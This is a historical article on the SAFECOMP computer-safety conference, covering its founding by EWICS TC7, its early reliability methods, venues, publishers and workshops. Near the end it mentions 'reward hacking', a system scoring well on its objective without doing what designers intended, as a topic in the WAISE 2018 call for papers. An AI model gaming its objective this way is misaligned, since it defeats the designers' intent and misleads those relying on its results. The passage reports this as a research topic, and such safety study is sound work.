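# The SAFECOMP conference: its history from 1979 to 2026

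## What is SAFECOMP, and why was it founded in 1979?

SAFECOMP (recent organisers write "SafeComp"), the International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability and Security, is an annual and mostly European conference on computers whose failure can kill, injure or cause serious damage. Technical Committee 7 of the European Workshop on Industrial Computer Systems (EWICS TC7), a committee of industrial and research engineers, started it in 1979. The 45th conference, held in Valencia on 22–25 September 2026, had a single track, so attendees could hear every paper. The committee still had its own half-hour session in the timetable, SafeComp's *Program at-a-Glance* (2026).

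Engineers call a system safety-critical when its failure can cause death, injury or serious damage to property or the environment. Ladkin (2019) gives the example of a level crossing, whose controls must let both cars and trains through, but not at the same time. Dependability is a broader term for whatever justifies relying on a computing system, including reliability (the system keeps working), availability (it works when needed), safety and security. The term came into use in the 1980s, partly because "reliability" already had a narrow statistical meaning. These qualities can conflict. For example, a level crossing whose barriers never open is safe but unavailable to drivers.

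Tom Anderson, a computer scientist at Newcastle upon Tyne, took up that conflict in an invited paper for the 1993 conference, published in Górski's *SAFECOMP '93* (1993). Anderson listed "safety is paramount" among the misconceptions of the wider computing world, because anyone who really held to it would almost always decide not to build the system. Anderson wanted engineers to ask how safe a system is and to quantify the answer as far as they could.

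### The trouble with software in the 1970s

For valves and relays, engineers in the 1970s had ways to get such a number. For programs they had no agreed one.

A draft by a working group of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, shows the older way of assessing risk. The group wrote it after a meeting in Venice in April 1972, and it is included in Purdue University's *Significant Accomplishments and Documentation of the International Purdue Workshop* (1977). For each conceivable fault, the engineer multiplies the part's failure rate by its operating time to estimate how often to expect the fault. The engineer also rates its severity from 1 (no injury) to 6 (a catastrophe with many dead). A third index rises as the time left to prevent an injury shrinks, and a fourth quantity measures lost revenue. The method depends on a failure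 rate, which exists for parts that wear out.

A mistake in a program causes a failure whenever a particular set of circumstances arises. Engineers call this a systematic failure, to distinguish it from the random failures of hardware, which can wear out. *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011), an article in the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia, explains why systematic failures are hard to deal with. Computers can fail in complex ways that people cannot always predict. Testing is necessary but not sufficient, and no method of calculating the probability of failure for complex systems containing software had won wide acceptance.

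Meanwhile, computers were being installed. By 1971, German engineers were writing about how difficult it was to prove that a process computer was safe enough for railway signalling, and a few years later others were preparing computers for the safety systems of nuclear power stations. Thomas Riley, in loss-prevention guidelines for process plants that the Purdue collection also reprints, advised owners to keep a second computer ready, which could do the firm's business work until the first one failed. A spare computer helps when a circuit burns out, but not when the program contains a mistake and both machines run the same program.

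### From Purdue to EWICS TC7

European engineers took up the problem in a forum that began in the United States. In 1963 the Instrument Society of America set up a workshop for people who used computers to control industrial processes directly. A second workshop, named after Purdue University in Indiana, began in 1969 and worked on standard programming languages for the same purpose. The two merged in 1973 into the International Purdue Workshop on Industrial Computer Systems. Its members came from manufacturers, users, universities and research institutes. They held regional meetings in Europe, North America and Japan each spring, and all met at Purdue each autumn. They drafted guidelines and proposed standards, but left the recognised standards bodies to issue them.

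The brief of the workshop's System Reliability, Safety and Security Committee was to seek the highest availability that the economics of an installation would allow, but its European branch concentrated on safety. The branch worked quickly. Number 19 in its series of working papers, by Wolfgang Ehrenberger, dates from April 1975, and number 37, by Rudolf Lauber, a professor at Stuttgart, is dated 7 October of the same year.

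H. Schüller of the Technical University of Munich worked on the hardware side, considering a reactor protection system made of three computers that acts when two of them agree. A fault in one computer might stay hidden for weeks until the next emergency shutdown (Schüller assumed 50 days), and by then a second computer might also have failed. Schüller therefore had the computers test themselves continuously, checking some parts within 200 milliseconds and the rest within 60 seconds. In a trial on a real computer, the output signals of the chips in its central unit were forced one after another to 0 and to 5 volts while it ran, and the time the test programs took to detect each fault was measured. Schüller reported that the programs could detect every dangerous component fault, and planned to use them at the Brunsbüttel and Philippsburg power stations. But Schüller also conceded that it was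 hardly possible to show that such tests are complete, and that the share of faults they miss sets the limit on the whole system.

H. Trauboth focused on the process of writing the software. A review board has to approve each phase before the next begins, from the requirements through two rounds of design to the finished program. Testing has five levels. At the lowest, a large computer simulates both the computer the program will run on and the plant; at the highest, the program runs with as much of the real equipment as possible. Trauboth's example is the flight computer of the Saturn V rocket. A board controls every change, and on projects with high safety standards, separate staff work only on checking the safety measures. Trauboth thought mathematical proof of a program's correctness was not yet feasible for large systems.

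Lauber agreed about proof but was less hopeful about the rest. "Safe Software by Functional Diversity" distinguishes two kinds of error. "Postnatal" errors appear when a hardware fault corrupts a correct program, and a two-out-of-three system can handle them. "Prenatal" errors are in the program from the start, and Lauber saw limits in each remedy for them. Rules for careful programming reduce errors but cannot show that none are left. Lauber cited the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that tests can show the presence of errors but never their absence. Formal verification worked only for fairly small programs, while realistic ones had between 16,000 and 64,000 instruction words, and it would have to be repeated after every change. Lauber thought that having independent programmers each write the whole program was "hardly realizable".

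Lauber's proposal needed fewer resources. It left the main program as it was and added a short second one to check its results by a different route. If the output is a quantity, the second program roughly estimates what is physically possible and compares the result with that estimate. If the output is a yes or a no, it reaches its own answer by another strategy. The same programmers can write both programs, and memory and running time do not double. An inspector can also follow the argument, since cars have two independent brakes of different kinds for the same reason. The paper contains no trial of the method, and the estimate cannot catch a wrong result that is plausible. Lauber also assumed that errors in the two programs would almost never cancel each other out.

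This European branch probably took the name EWICS between 1979 and 1985, though the exact date is not clear and both names may have been in use for a time. Lauber's paper of October 1975 is headed "European Purdue Workshop". In January 1979 the newsletter of the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), *NL 1979_1* (1979), still listed "Purdue Europe" among the organisers of a symposium due that October. *SAFECOMP82*, Bergman's (1982) travel report on the second SAFECOMP, reproduces an agenda headed "International Purdue Workshop", but that meeting took place at Purdue itself, so the heading is little evidence of what the Europeans called themselves at home. By 1985 the committee had published a book under the name EWICS. The European Commission had sponsored the committee's work since 1978, according to a foreword by M. Carpentier, a director general there, in Redmill's *Dependability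 of Critical Computer Systems* (1989). Later accounts, such as a 1995 conference notice on CORDIS, the Commission's research information service, say that EWICS TC7 started SAFECOMP in 1979, which may date the new name a little too early.

TC7 and the Purdue committee were the same committee. The library record for Redmill and Bishop's *Dependability of critical computer systems* (1988) gives TC7's full title as "Systems Reliability, Safety, and Security", which is the Purdue committee's name with one letter added. The Purdue Workshop had also been Working Group 5.4 of the International Federation for Information Processing, and a working group with that number co-sponsored SAFECOMP in 1993.

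### Stuttgart, May 1979

The first SAFECOMP took place in Stuttgart, Lauber's city, on 16–18 May 1979. Formally, it was an IFAC workshop on the safety of computer control systems. The Purdue Workshop was already linked to IFAC through the federation's computer committee, which may be why the meeting carried IFAC's name. Pergamon Press published the proceedings, Lauber's *Safety of computer control systems*, in 1980.

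The volume has 25 papers besides Lauber's introduction. Four of the five men who wrote the European working papers in the Purdue collection appear in it again: Lauber, Trauboth, Schüller and W. Schwier. Ehrenberger appears too. The first SAFECOMP was largely the committee presenting its own work in public, alongside other contributors.

Five of the 25 titles name reactors or nuclear plants, and a sixth paper, on experience with computers at British power plants, may belong with them. No title mentions railways or chemical works. Most of the papers are about methods that would serve in any of these industries:

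| Subject | Examples from the 1979 programme |
|---|---|
| Diverse software and systems | An experiment with software diversity for reactor protection; a specification language used in developing safety software twice; a microcomputer system with diverse parallel channels |
| Validation | A survey of ways to validate safety-related software; the design and validation of a reactor protection program; graphs of how data flow through a program |
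| Fail-safe hardware and fault detection | A fail-safe comparator for analogue signals; failure detection in microcomputers; redundancy combined with test programs |
| Management and documentation | Safety in project management; guidelines for documenting safety-related computers |

One or two papers, such as T. Adjarov's on optimising a servosystem, look like ordinary control engineering.

Software diversity in the full sense is the method that Lauber had thought impracticable four years earlier. Two teams independently write programs from the same specification, and a comparator checks the outputs against each other. In an invented example, a reactor has to shut down when its coolant passes 320 °C, and three sensors measure the temperature. The first team's program averages the three readings, and the second team's takes the middle one. One day the coolant is at 330 °C, but one sensor has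 failed and reads zero. The average is 220 °C, so the first program does not signal a shutdown. The middle reading is still 330 °C, so the second program does. The comparator detects the disagreement and shuts the reactor down, whichever program is right. This only works if the comparator itself does not fail dangerously, hence the interest in fail-safe comparators. The method also causes some needless shutdowns. And if the specification had wrongly given the limit as 350 °C, both programs would have let the reactor keep running at 330 °C, even if neither contained a programming error.

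Engineers did use the idea. According to Bergman, Udo Voges of the nuclear research centre at Karlsruhe spoke at the second SAFECOMP about a German breeder reactor's shutdown system, whose programmers used three languages. Voges wanted to prevent a single mistake in a compiler, the program that translates code for the machine, from appearing throughout the system.

Sandro Bologna, who presented the reactor protection program in Stuttgart and later worked for the Italian nuclear energy commission's laboratory near Rome, described the founding in *CFP*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers (Bologna, 2016). He names Lauber, Ehrenberger, Robert Taylor and "many others" as fellow founders, and says the purpose was to bring industry and academia together to talk about real problems. He thinks that academics later took over. His account might be a little rosy, since he wrote it 37 years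 afterwards as part of an argument about what the conference had become, but the 1979 programme supports it fairly well. The longest paper by some way, at 22 pages, is B. K. Daniels's report on the British power plants, and another deals with how to inspect process computers in nuclear stations.

### The guidelines and IEC 61508

The committee did more than run the conference. *EWICS*, an entry in CIPedia, an online glossary on critical infrastructure protection, lists the workshop's mission as education, information exchange, and standards and guidelines. The work on standards and guidelines dates back to Purdue. In 1985 TC7 published a book on software development and documentation for safety-related computers. Its collected guidelines followed in three volumes between 1988 and 1990, the first two edited by Felix Redmill and the third by P. G. Bishop. Carpentier wrote in the foreword that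 the guidelines had influenced international standards bodies, but did not name a standard, and Carpentier's department had sponsored the work.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic and computer-based safety systems, provides better evidence. It grades safety functions into four "safety integrity levels" according to how much depends on them. Its seventh part is a catalogue of techniques, each with an aim, a description and some reading. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (2009) reproduces the 2000 text unchanged. Its annex on avoiding systematic failures refers readers to all three EWICS volumes, the first for project management, the second for checklists and the third for formal methods (ways of writing a specification as mathematics so that it can be checked for contradictions).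 The annex also cites the 1985 book for documentation, along with papers from SAFECOMP 1983, 1988 and 1992. Bologna is an author of the 1988 paper.

That may not amount to much, because the annex is informative, meaning that nobody has to follow it. The drafters also warn that the references are basic reading or examples and may not be the state of the art. The only reference in their entry on diverse hardware, where they define functional diversity, is to an American guide for chemical plants.

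The usual account traces the standard to work by others. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the regulator for safety at work, published a booklet on microprocessors in industry in 1981 and fuller guidelines in 1987, and the response to those showed a demand for one standard across industries. The ILO Encyclopaedia article adds a German draft standard and American work for the process industries to this history, but doesn't mention EWICS. The citations show that the drafters knew the committee's books and thought them worth recommending. They don't show whether TC7 contributed to the standard's central idea, which is to set the required level of safety by the size of the risk.

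## Where and when has SAFECOMP met, and who has published it?

After Stuttgart, SAFECOMP did not meet for three years. It has now had 45 editions, two in the United States and the rest in Europe. In the table, LNCS stands for Lecture Notes in Computer Science, a book series published by Springer.

| No. | Year | City | Country | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1979 | Stuttgart | West Germany | Pergamon, for IFAC |
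| 2 | 1982 | West Lafayette | United States | Unclear |
| 3 | 1983 | Cambridge | United Kingdom | Pergamon, for IFAC |
| 4 | 1985 | Como | Italy | Pergamon, for IFAC |
| 5 | 1986 | Sarlat | France | Pergamon, for IFAC |
| 6 | 1987 | Manchester (Altrincham) | United Kingdom | Elsevier Applied Science |
| 7 | 1988 | Fulda | West Germany | Pergamon, for IFAC |
| 8 | 1989 | Vienna | Austria | Pergamon, for IFAC |
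| 9 | 1990 | Gatwick | United Kingdom | Pergamon, for IFAC |
| 10 | 1991 | Trondheim | Norway | Pergamon, for IFAC |
| 11 | 1992 | Zürich | Switzerland | Pergamon, for IFAC |
| 12 | 1993 | Poznań | Poland | Springer |
| 13 | 1994 | Anaheim | United States | Unclear |
| 14 | 1995 | Belgirate | Italy | Springer |
| 15 | 1996 | Vienna | Austria | Springer |
| 16 | 1997 | York | United Kingdom | Springer |
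| 17 | 1998 | Heidelberg | Germany | Springer, LNCS 1516 |
| 18 | 1999 | Toulouse | France | Springer, LNCS 1698 |
| 19 | 2000 | Rotterdam | Netherlands | Springer, LNCS 1943 |
| 20 | 2001 | Budapest | Hungary | Springer, LNCS 2187 |
| 21 | 2002 | Catania | Italy | Springer, LNCS 2434 |
| 22 | 2003 | Edinburgh | United Kingdom | Springer, LNCS 2788 |
| 23 | 2004 | Potsdam | Germany | Springer, LNCS 3219 |
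| 24 | 2005 | Fredrikstad | Norway | Springer, LNCS 3688 |
| 25 | 2006 | Gdańsk | Poland | Springer, LNCS 4166 |
| 26 | 2007 | Nuremberg | Germany | Springer, LNCS 4680 |
| 27 | 2008 | Newcastle upon Tyne | United Kingdom | Springer, LNCS 5219 |
| 28 | 2009 | Hamburg | Germany | Springer, LNCS 5775 |
| 29 | 2010 | Vienna | Austria | Springer, LNCS 6351 |
| 30 | 2011 | Naples | Italy | Springer, LNCS 6894 |
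| 31 | 2012 | Magdeburg | Germany | Springer, LNCS 7612; workshops 7613 |
| 32 | 2013 | Toulouse | France | Springer, LNCS 8153; workshops in the HAL archive |
| 33 | 2014 | Florence | Italy | Springer, LNCS 8666; workshops 8696 |
| 34 | 2015 | Delft | Netherlands | Springer, LNCS 9337; workshops 9338 |
| 35 | 2016 | Trondheim | Norway | Springer, LNCS 9922; workshops 9923 |
| 36 | 2017 | Trento | Italy | Springer, LNCS 10488; workshops 10489 |
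| 37 | 2018 | Västerås | Sweden | Springer, LNCS 11093; workshops 11094 |
| 38 | 2019 | Turku | Finland | Springer, LNCS 11698; workshops 11699 |
| 39 | 2020 | Lisbon (held online) | Portugal | Springer, LNCS 12234; workshops 12235 |
| 40 | 2021 | York | United Kingdom | Springer, LNCS 12852; workshops 12853 |
| 41 | 2022 | Munich | Germany | Springer, LNCS 13414; workshops 13415 |
| 42 | 2023 | Toulouse | France | Springer, LNCS 14181; workshops 14182 |
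| 43 | 2024 | Florence | Italy | Springer, LNCS |
| 44 | 2025 | Stockholm | Sweden | Springer, LNCS; workshops 15955 |
| 45 | 2026 | Valencia | Spain | Springer, LNCS |

The table follows dblp, the main bibliography of computer science, for 1993 to 2023. Its page *International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security (SAFECOMP)* has an entry for every year in that period except 1994. For earlier editions, the table relies mostly on library catalogues.

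### The missing years

SAFECOMP has been annual since 1985, but it was not held in 1980, 1981 or 1984. Those three gaps account for there being 45 editions in the 48 calendar years from 1979 to 2026. The second edition was at Purdue University in 1982 and the third at Cambridge in 1983. The reference list of *The dependability approach to critical computing systems* (1987) places the fourth at Como in October 1985. The later numbering fits an annual conference, with the fifth edition at Sarlat in 1986 and the twelfth at Poznań in 1993.

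The Manchester edition dates from 1987. SAFECOMP's *About the Conference*, a page from the 1999 organisers, lists Manchester among the past hosts without a date. The Safety and Reliability Society held a symposium at Altrincham, just outside Manchester, on 11–12 November 1987, and the EWICS committee co-sponsored the proceedings, *Achieving safety and reliability with computer systems* (1987).

Daniels, who had given the long paper on British power plants in Stuttgart, edited the book but did not treat the symposium as a SAFECOMP. He dated the SAFECOMP workshops so far to 1979, 1982, 1983, 1985 and 1986, and described the new book only as "closely related" to them. The committee must have counted the symposium as its sixth edition, though, because otherwise Poznań would have been the eleventh. The other undated hosts were Gatwick in 1990, Trondheim in 1991 and Anaheim in 1994.

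### Purdue University, October 1982

The second SAFECOMP ran from 11 to 14 October 1982 in West Lafayette, Indiana. According to Bergman's travel report, seventy-odd people from ten countries came (the second digit is missing from the scan of the typescript). Each of the six sessions began with an hour and a half of papers, followed by a panel and a general discussion of roughly 45 minutes each. The last morning was for recommendations.

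The six themes were specification languages, the interface between people and machines, operating systems, redundancy, verification and validation, and maintenance. Lauber, who spoke in the first session, had become more hopeful about software since 1975. He now had a commercial software package, EPOS80, that checked a specification for gaps and contradictions and helped generate code from it. Bergman found Lauber "rather optimistic" for thinking that good design tools could one day remove all software faults.

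Several speakers came from companies that sold computers. August Systems of Oregon had a process computer with three processors and a voting circuit that compared their outputs and could cut off the one that disagreed. R. L. Anderson, a vice president of the firm, described a way for three such computers to reach agreement, and said it could raise the average time between failures from one year to 300,000 years. That figure can only cover hardware faults, not mistakes in the program. Stratus Computer's machines compared processor outputs on each circuit board at every clock tick and stopped a board when they differed. The board was restarted if diagnostic tests then showed that the fault was temporary.

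E. F. Miller, of a software research company, estimated that each pass of code inspection finds about 80% of the errors. At that rate, a program with 100 errors would have 20 left after the first pass and 4 after the second.

Other sessions dealt with the people who run the plants. Some participants, especially those from electricity companies, thought operators should design their own displays, because an operator often has a more complex mental model of the plant than its designer does. Jean-Marie Rata of Électricité de France described the maintenance of 14,000 processors spread over more than 15 plants. One problem was how to keep maintenance staff from introducing the same mistake into systems deliberately made diverse.

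Bergman thought that covering all these subjects in one conference gave a good overall picture of the state of the art. But participants pointed out that other IFAC workshops and conferences already covered each one separately. The case for holding SAFECOMP therefore rested on bringing the subjects together for the sake of safety.

Plans for the third edition were on the last morning's agenda, and Bergman attached the call for papers. The Institution of Electrical Engineers was organising it in Cambridge for 20–22 September 1983. Authors had until 30 November 1982 to send a one-page synopsis, and those the programme committee chose then typed up to 4,000 words, in English only, on special sheets. The call lists the "European Workshop on Industrial Computer Systems" as a partner, so the European branch of the Purdue Workshop had taken that name by the autumn of 1982, earlier than its 1985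 book would show.

### From Pergamon to Springer

Pergamon Press published nine of the first eleven editions on IFAC's behalf. The volumes kept the title of Lauber's 1979 proceedings, *Safety of computer control systems*, and added the year. They were fairly thin. Quirk's *Safety of computer control systems 1986 (Safecomp '86)* (1986), from the Sarlat meeting, has 193 numbered pages, and the Vienna volume, Kopacek, Genser and Schoitsch's *Safety of computer control systems 1989 (SAFECOMP '89)* (1989), has 149. IFAC called the Vienna meeting a workshop, but it called the meetings in Fulda the year before and Zürich in 1992 symposia.

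The exceptions are the 1987 symposium, whose proceedings Elsevier Applied Science published, and the 1982 meeting, for which no published volume has been found.

In 1993 the publisher, the title and the main sponsor all changed. Springer's London office published Górski's proceedings from Poznań under the name "International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability and Security". EWICS TC7 was the main sponsor, and the five co-sponsors included the Austrian Computer Society and a research office of the US Army, but not IFAC. Pergamon had been printing the books for IFAC, so the change of sponsor probably explains the change of publisher. IFAC was a sponsor again by 1999, but the proceedings stayed with Springer.

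The publisher of the 1994 edition in Anaheim is unclear. dblp has no entry for it, and neither does SAFECOMP's own list of proceedings, which covers 1993 to 2012. Both American editions are therefore missing from the otherwise nearly complete run of books. CORDIS's *Safecomp'95* (1995) listed the next volume for publication on 11 October 1995, the day the conference opened.

SAFECOMP entered LNCS in 1998 with volume 1516, which Wolfgang Ehrenberger edited. Springer was already the publisher, so authors would hardly have noticed the change, but libraries and readers would have. Libraries had to find and order the earlier Springer books one by one, whereas those with a standing order for LNCS now received SAFECOMP automatically, and each edition had a volume number in the series.

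LNCS publishes so many volumes that inclusion is not in itself a sign of quality. The proceedings of a European software engineering conference were volume 289 in 1987, and those of the 2025 SAFECOMP workshops are volume 15955. The series has grown more than tenfold since SAFECOMP joined it.

The workshops that meet the day before the main conference first had their own LNCS volume in 2012. In 2013 the organisers instead put the papers from four workshops in HAL, a French open-access archive. SAFECOMP's collection there also includes two tutorials, one of them on security for people who approve safety systems. SAFECOMP has had a second LNCS volume every year since 2014.

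The books still do not cover everything. The hosts of the 2025 edition counted a record eight workshops, but *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2025 Workshops. Proceedings*, edited by Törngren (2026), has papers from six.

### Hosts

Germany has hosted eight editions, including the two in West Germany, and Britain and Italy have hosted seven each, together nearly half of the total. France has hosted four, Austria and Norway three each, and nine other countries one or two each. No country has hosted two editions in a row. Toulouse and Vienna have each hosted three, and York, Trondheim and Florence two each. The conference first met east of the former Iron Curtain in 1993, in Poznań, and later met in Budapest and Gdańsk. Every edition since 2001 has been in September.

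SAFECOMP tends to meet where its committee members work. Erwin Schoitsch, of the Austrian research centre at Seibersdorf, edited or co-edited the proceedings of all three Vienna conferences, in 1989, 1996 and 2010. Janusz Górski edited the proceedings of both conferences in Poland, and Floor Koornneef co-edited those of both conferences in the Netherlands. Karama Kanoun and Mohamed Kaâniche, both of the LAAS research laboratory in Toulouse, helped to organise the 1999 conference there, and Kaâniche co-edited the proceedings when it returned in 2013.

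The circle around SAFECOMP was small. Every volume that dblp records from 1995 to 2002 has at least one editor who was on the 29-member programme committee of 1993. The editor was not always local to the venue, since Udo Voges of Karlsruhe edited the Budapest volume.

A later example of continuity is Friedemann Bitsch, who co-edited the main proceedings every year from 2016 to 2023, in eight different countries.

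The host need not be a university. An institute of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre organised the 1995 edition and added SAFECOMP's first exhibition of software tools. There does not seem to be a formal bidding contest. Organisers have often used one SAFECOMP to prepare another since 1982, when John Baylis of Britain's Central Electricity Research Laboratory presented the plans for the next edition at Purdue. Baylis went on to edit the Cambridge proceedings, *Safety of computer control systems 1983 (Safecomp '83)* (1983), for which the library catalogue spells his name "Bayliss".

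*The 44th International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability and Security* (2025), a set of slides from KTH, the Stockholm university that hosted the 2025 edition, includes a planning chart that starts in 2022 and sets the SAFECOMP conferences alongside EWICS meetings. KTH began preparing while a decision was still pending, and the layout suggests that the committee would make it. KTH then applied to use Stockholm's city hall, hired an outside firm for services and put together a package for sponsors.

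On 16 September 2024, the day before the Florence edition opened, the EWICS meeting covered the programme committee, the organising committee, sponsors and a draft call for papers. The programme committee was due to meet the following April. EWICS met again for a full day in September 2025 while the hosts prepared the building. The hosts held the conference dinner beside the *Vasa*, a warship that sank on its maiden voyage in 1628, and asked delegates a quiz question about the ship's connection with SAFECOMP.

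SAFECOMP met in Spain for the first time in 2026, 47 years after the conference began, according to the ITACA Institute's *ITACA researchers organise SafeComp 2026*. The institute is part of the polytechnic university in Valencia, the host city. Its research group led by Juan Carlos García organised the conference. The group works on fault-tolerant systems, a subject close to SAFECOMP's oldest concerns.

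### The pandemic editions

The 2020 conference was due to be held in Lisbon, also for the first time. In SafeComp's *39th International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability and Security* (2020), the organisers announced "with much regret" that they would hold it online instead, before they had worked out how. They kept the dates, 15–18 September, and the plan for four workshops and a single track. The programme committee had chosen 29 papers from 116 submissions, five of them on condition of changes. Springer published both volumes as usual, with Lisbon on the title page.

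The books are therefore poor evidence of whether people travelled to the listed city. dblp lists "York, UK" for 2021, but it lists "Lisbon, Portugal" for 2020 in the same form, so it is uncertain whether anyone gathered in York in 2021.

The next year the conference returned to a physical venue. Fraunhofer IKS's *SAFECOMP 2022* has video from Munich, where the institute, part of Germany's Fraunhofer network for applied research, hosted the conference with the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg. SASSUR, a workshop on how to show that critical systems are safe, had met at every edition from 2012 to 2019, but SASSUR's *previous editions* lists no meeting in 2020 or 2021 and an online one in 2022. The workshop met in person again in 2023, in Toulouse.

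## Who takes part in SAFECOMP, and what do they present?

The 1993 programme in Poznań had 30 papers in eleven sessions, three invited talks and a panel. The authors came from 16 countries, four of them outside Europe. The 2026 conference programme has 23 papers in ten sessions, three keynotes and 30 very short "position papers".

Some people appear in both the 1993 and 2026 programmes. Erwin Schoitsch chaired a session in each year. Robin Bloomfield sat on the 1993 programme committee and wrote a paper for the 2026 conference in Valencia. Martin Rothfelder co-wrote a 1993 paper on certifying a train-control computer while it was still being designed, and chaired the session on hazard analysis in 2026.

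| Subject | Poznań, 1993 | Valencia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | A case study of HAZOP; clinical laboratory systems | Unsafe commands in STPA; mapping risks to undersea cables |
| Fault tolerance | Redundant processes; voting schemes | Injecting faults into chip designs; networked medical devices |
| Testing | Estimating a zero probability of failure | Choosing which tests to run first (two papers) |
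| Security | Encryption; a virus-resistant network interface; audit trails | Forensics after attacks on control rooms; checking devices remotely |
| Programming languages | Two new languages for critical systems | Carrying C++ coding rules over to Rust |
| Formal methods | The opening session, with four papers | No session of that name |
| Safety cases | None by title | Probability in safety arguments; finding flaws in them from accident reports |
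| Machine learning | None by title | About half the papers |

SAFECOMP papers still cover most of the older subjects, though the methods have changed. HAZOP, which M. F. Chudleigh of Cambridge Consultants presented in 1993, comes from the chemical industry. A team goes through a design part by part and asks what would happen if there were more of something than intended, less of it, or none. In STPA, the subject of a 2026 paper by Nicholas Petrunti and colleagues, a team starts from the commands in a system and works out when each would be dangerous. At a level crossing, a command to raise the barriers is unsafe if a train is coming, as is a command to lower them that arrives too late.

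Formal methods and programming languages are less prominent as session headings than they used to be, but formal work still appears in other sessions, such as in a 2026 paper on training machine-learning models. The change in the industries covered is easier to see. Three of the 1993 papers were about trains and one was about the protection software of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, while none was about cars. In 2026, seven of the 53 papers and position papers were about road vehicles, and no title mentioned railways or nuclear power. A single year may not be representative, however, since two of the 20 papers in 2018 were about railways.

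Safety cases are a newer topic at SAFECOMP. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In Valencia, Bloomfield and John Rushby presented a new way to attach probabilities to such arguments, which addresses the long-standing problem of quantifying software safety.

### Two contributions

In an invited paper in 1993, which Górski printed first in the proceedings, Anderson examined how to define a safe system. A first definition might be that the system will not kill anyone, but Anderson asked whether it should also cover injuries, damage to the environment and financial losses large enough to affect people's well-being. Widening the definition to "will not harm anyone" raises the question of whether the system must never cause harm under any circumstances.

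Anderson suggested calling a system safe if it will not cause an accident, but admitted that "accident" must then be defined. Engineers can then describe how unsafe a system is by its risk, which combines the likelihood of losses with their size. Anderson thought there was no single correct definition, and cared more that engineers answer these questions than which answers they choose. Engineers who cannot measure safety can still rank or compare systems, but Anderson wanted them to regard that as a deficiency.

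The 2026 example is an experiment from one of the workshops. Joaquín Gracia-Morán and colleagues in Valencia studied a neural network (a program that learns from examples) whose artificial neurons communicate in short pulses. Each neuron adds up the signals it receives, slowly loses that total, and sends a pulse when the total passes a threshold. The team corrupted several neighbouring bits of memory at a time and checked whether the network still classified its input correctly.

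The network usually still gave the right answer when faults were planted in it, according to GSTF's *DAIES 2026* (2026), a blog by the research group that organised the conference. The most critical values were the parameters of the pulsing neurons, so a designer with limited resources would protect those first. The blog does not give a failure rate, although the network's errors matter most in a safety-critical system. Planting faults on purpose is older than the conference, since Schüller's trial did so in the 1970s.

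### Attendance and the single track

By the late 1990s, SAFECOMP typically attracted up to 150 people, according to SAFECOMP'97's *General Information* (1997). That was about twice the attendance at Purdue in 1982. In 2025, people from more than 20 countries came to Stockholm, KTH (2025) reported. According to the hosts' closing slides, 198 people attended the conference and workshops together, and 140 attended the conference. About 60% of participants came from abroad.

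The main conference may therefore be no bigger than it was in the 1990s, and the workshops may account for most of the growth. There does not seem to be a public figure for 2026.

The 1997 organisers already called SAFECOMP a "one-stream conference". Digital Futures' *SafeComp 2025* (2025) credits the format with helping academics and people from industry to talk to each other unusually directly. Digital Futures, a Stockholm research centre, co-sponsored that edition, so it had a reason to praise it. But with only one stream, a railway engineer does hear a session on medical devices that they would never have chosen.

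Using one room instead of two halves the time available for presentations. In Valencia each paper had half an hour, so the 23 papers filled eleven and a half hours of a three-day conference. The 30 position papers, which SafeComp 2026 describes as a place for new ideas, opinions and unfinished work, shared three half-hour slots, or three minutes each. Their authors then stood by posters during a long coffee break.

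Górski wrote in 1993 that many more good papers had come in than the programme could hold. The main volume for 2025, *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security*, has only 15 papers from 79 submissions. The 2020 committee chose 29 papers for a single track and the 2026 committee chose 23, so the single track in Stockholm in 2025 probably had room for more than 15. The 2025 committee must have turned some papers down for reasons other than space.

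### The workshop day

The workshops run in parallel and together publish more papers than the main conference. In 2018 the five workshops had 49 papers and the main programme had 20. The workshop figure is a count of the titles in dblp's *37th SAFECOMP Workshops 2018*.

The number of workshops has grown unevenly since then. There were four in 2020, six in 2023, four in 2024 and a record eight in 2025. *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2024 Workshops. Proceedings* (2024) contains 36 of the 64 papers submitted that year.

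One of those eight, the Scandinavian Conference on System and Software Safety, was a conference in its own right. The consulting firm Addalot organised it with KTH as part of SAFECOMP and charged a separate fee, with a discount for EWICS members (Addalot, 2025). In 2026 SAFECOMP again had eight workshops, three of them new, according to SafeComp 2026's *Workshops at SafeComp*.

DECSoS (Dependable Smart Embedded Cyber-Physical Systems and Systems-of-Systems) is the oldest of the current series and held its 21st meeting in Valencia. It covers computers built into machines, and networks of such machines. The numbering fits one meeting a year since 2006. A working group of ERCIM, a consortium of European research institutes, has co-organised DECSoS for many years. Schoitsch and Amund Skavhaug represent the group there, according to ERCIM News (2025). The 12 papers in 2018 ranged from navigation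 for drone swarms to tests for a common kind of memory error.

SASSUR held its 13th meeting in 2026. At the 2018 meeting, Tim Gonschorek and colleagues compared two ways of drawing fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

Workshop papers can report early work, but they are still refereed. DECSoS and the other 2025 workshops required at least three independent reviewers for each paper.

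### Machine learning

The Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering (WAISE) first met in 2018 and held its ninth meeting in 2026. It was the largest of the workshops in its first year, with 17 papers.

The call for papers in *WAISE 2018*, which Faria (2018) forwarded to a mailing list of safety engineers, explains the engineering problem. In older systems, engineers model the environment and write a program for it. A machine-learning system adapts to its environment from data, and people may be unable to follow how the model reaches a decision. This makes a self-driving car harder to certify, because an inspector has no written logic to follow.

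The call's topics ranged widely, from safety standards and certification to the trolley problem in moral philosophy and "reward hacking", in which a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what its designers wanted. The steering committee included Stuart Russell, an artificial intelligence researcher at Berkeley, and Philip Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University.

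Most of the papers were closer to SAFECOMP's usual concerns. Six were about automated road vehicles, and several dealt with how to handle uncertainty in a model's perception. There were also papers on autonomous weapons and the neuropsychology of human values, topics that would have been very unusual at the Poznań conference.

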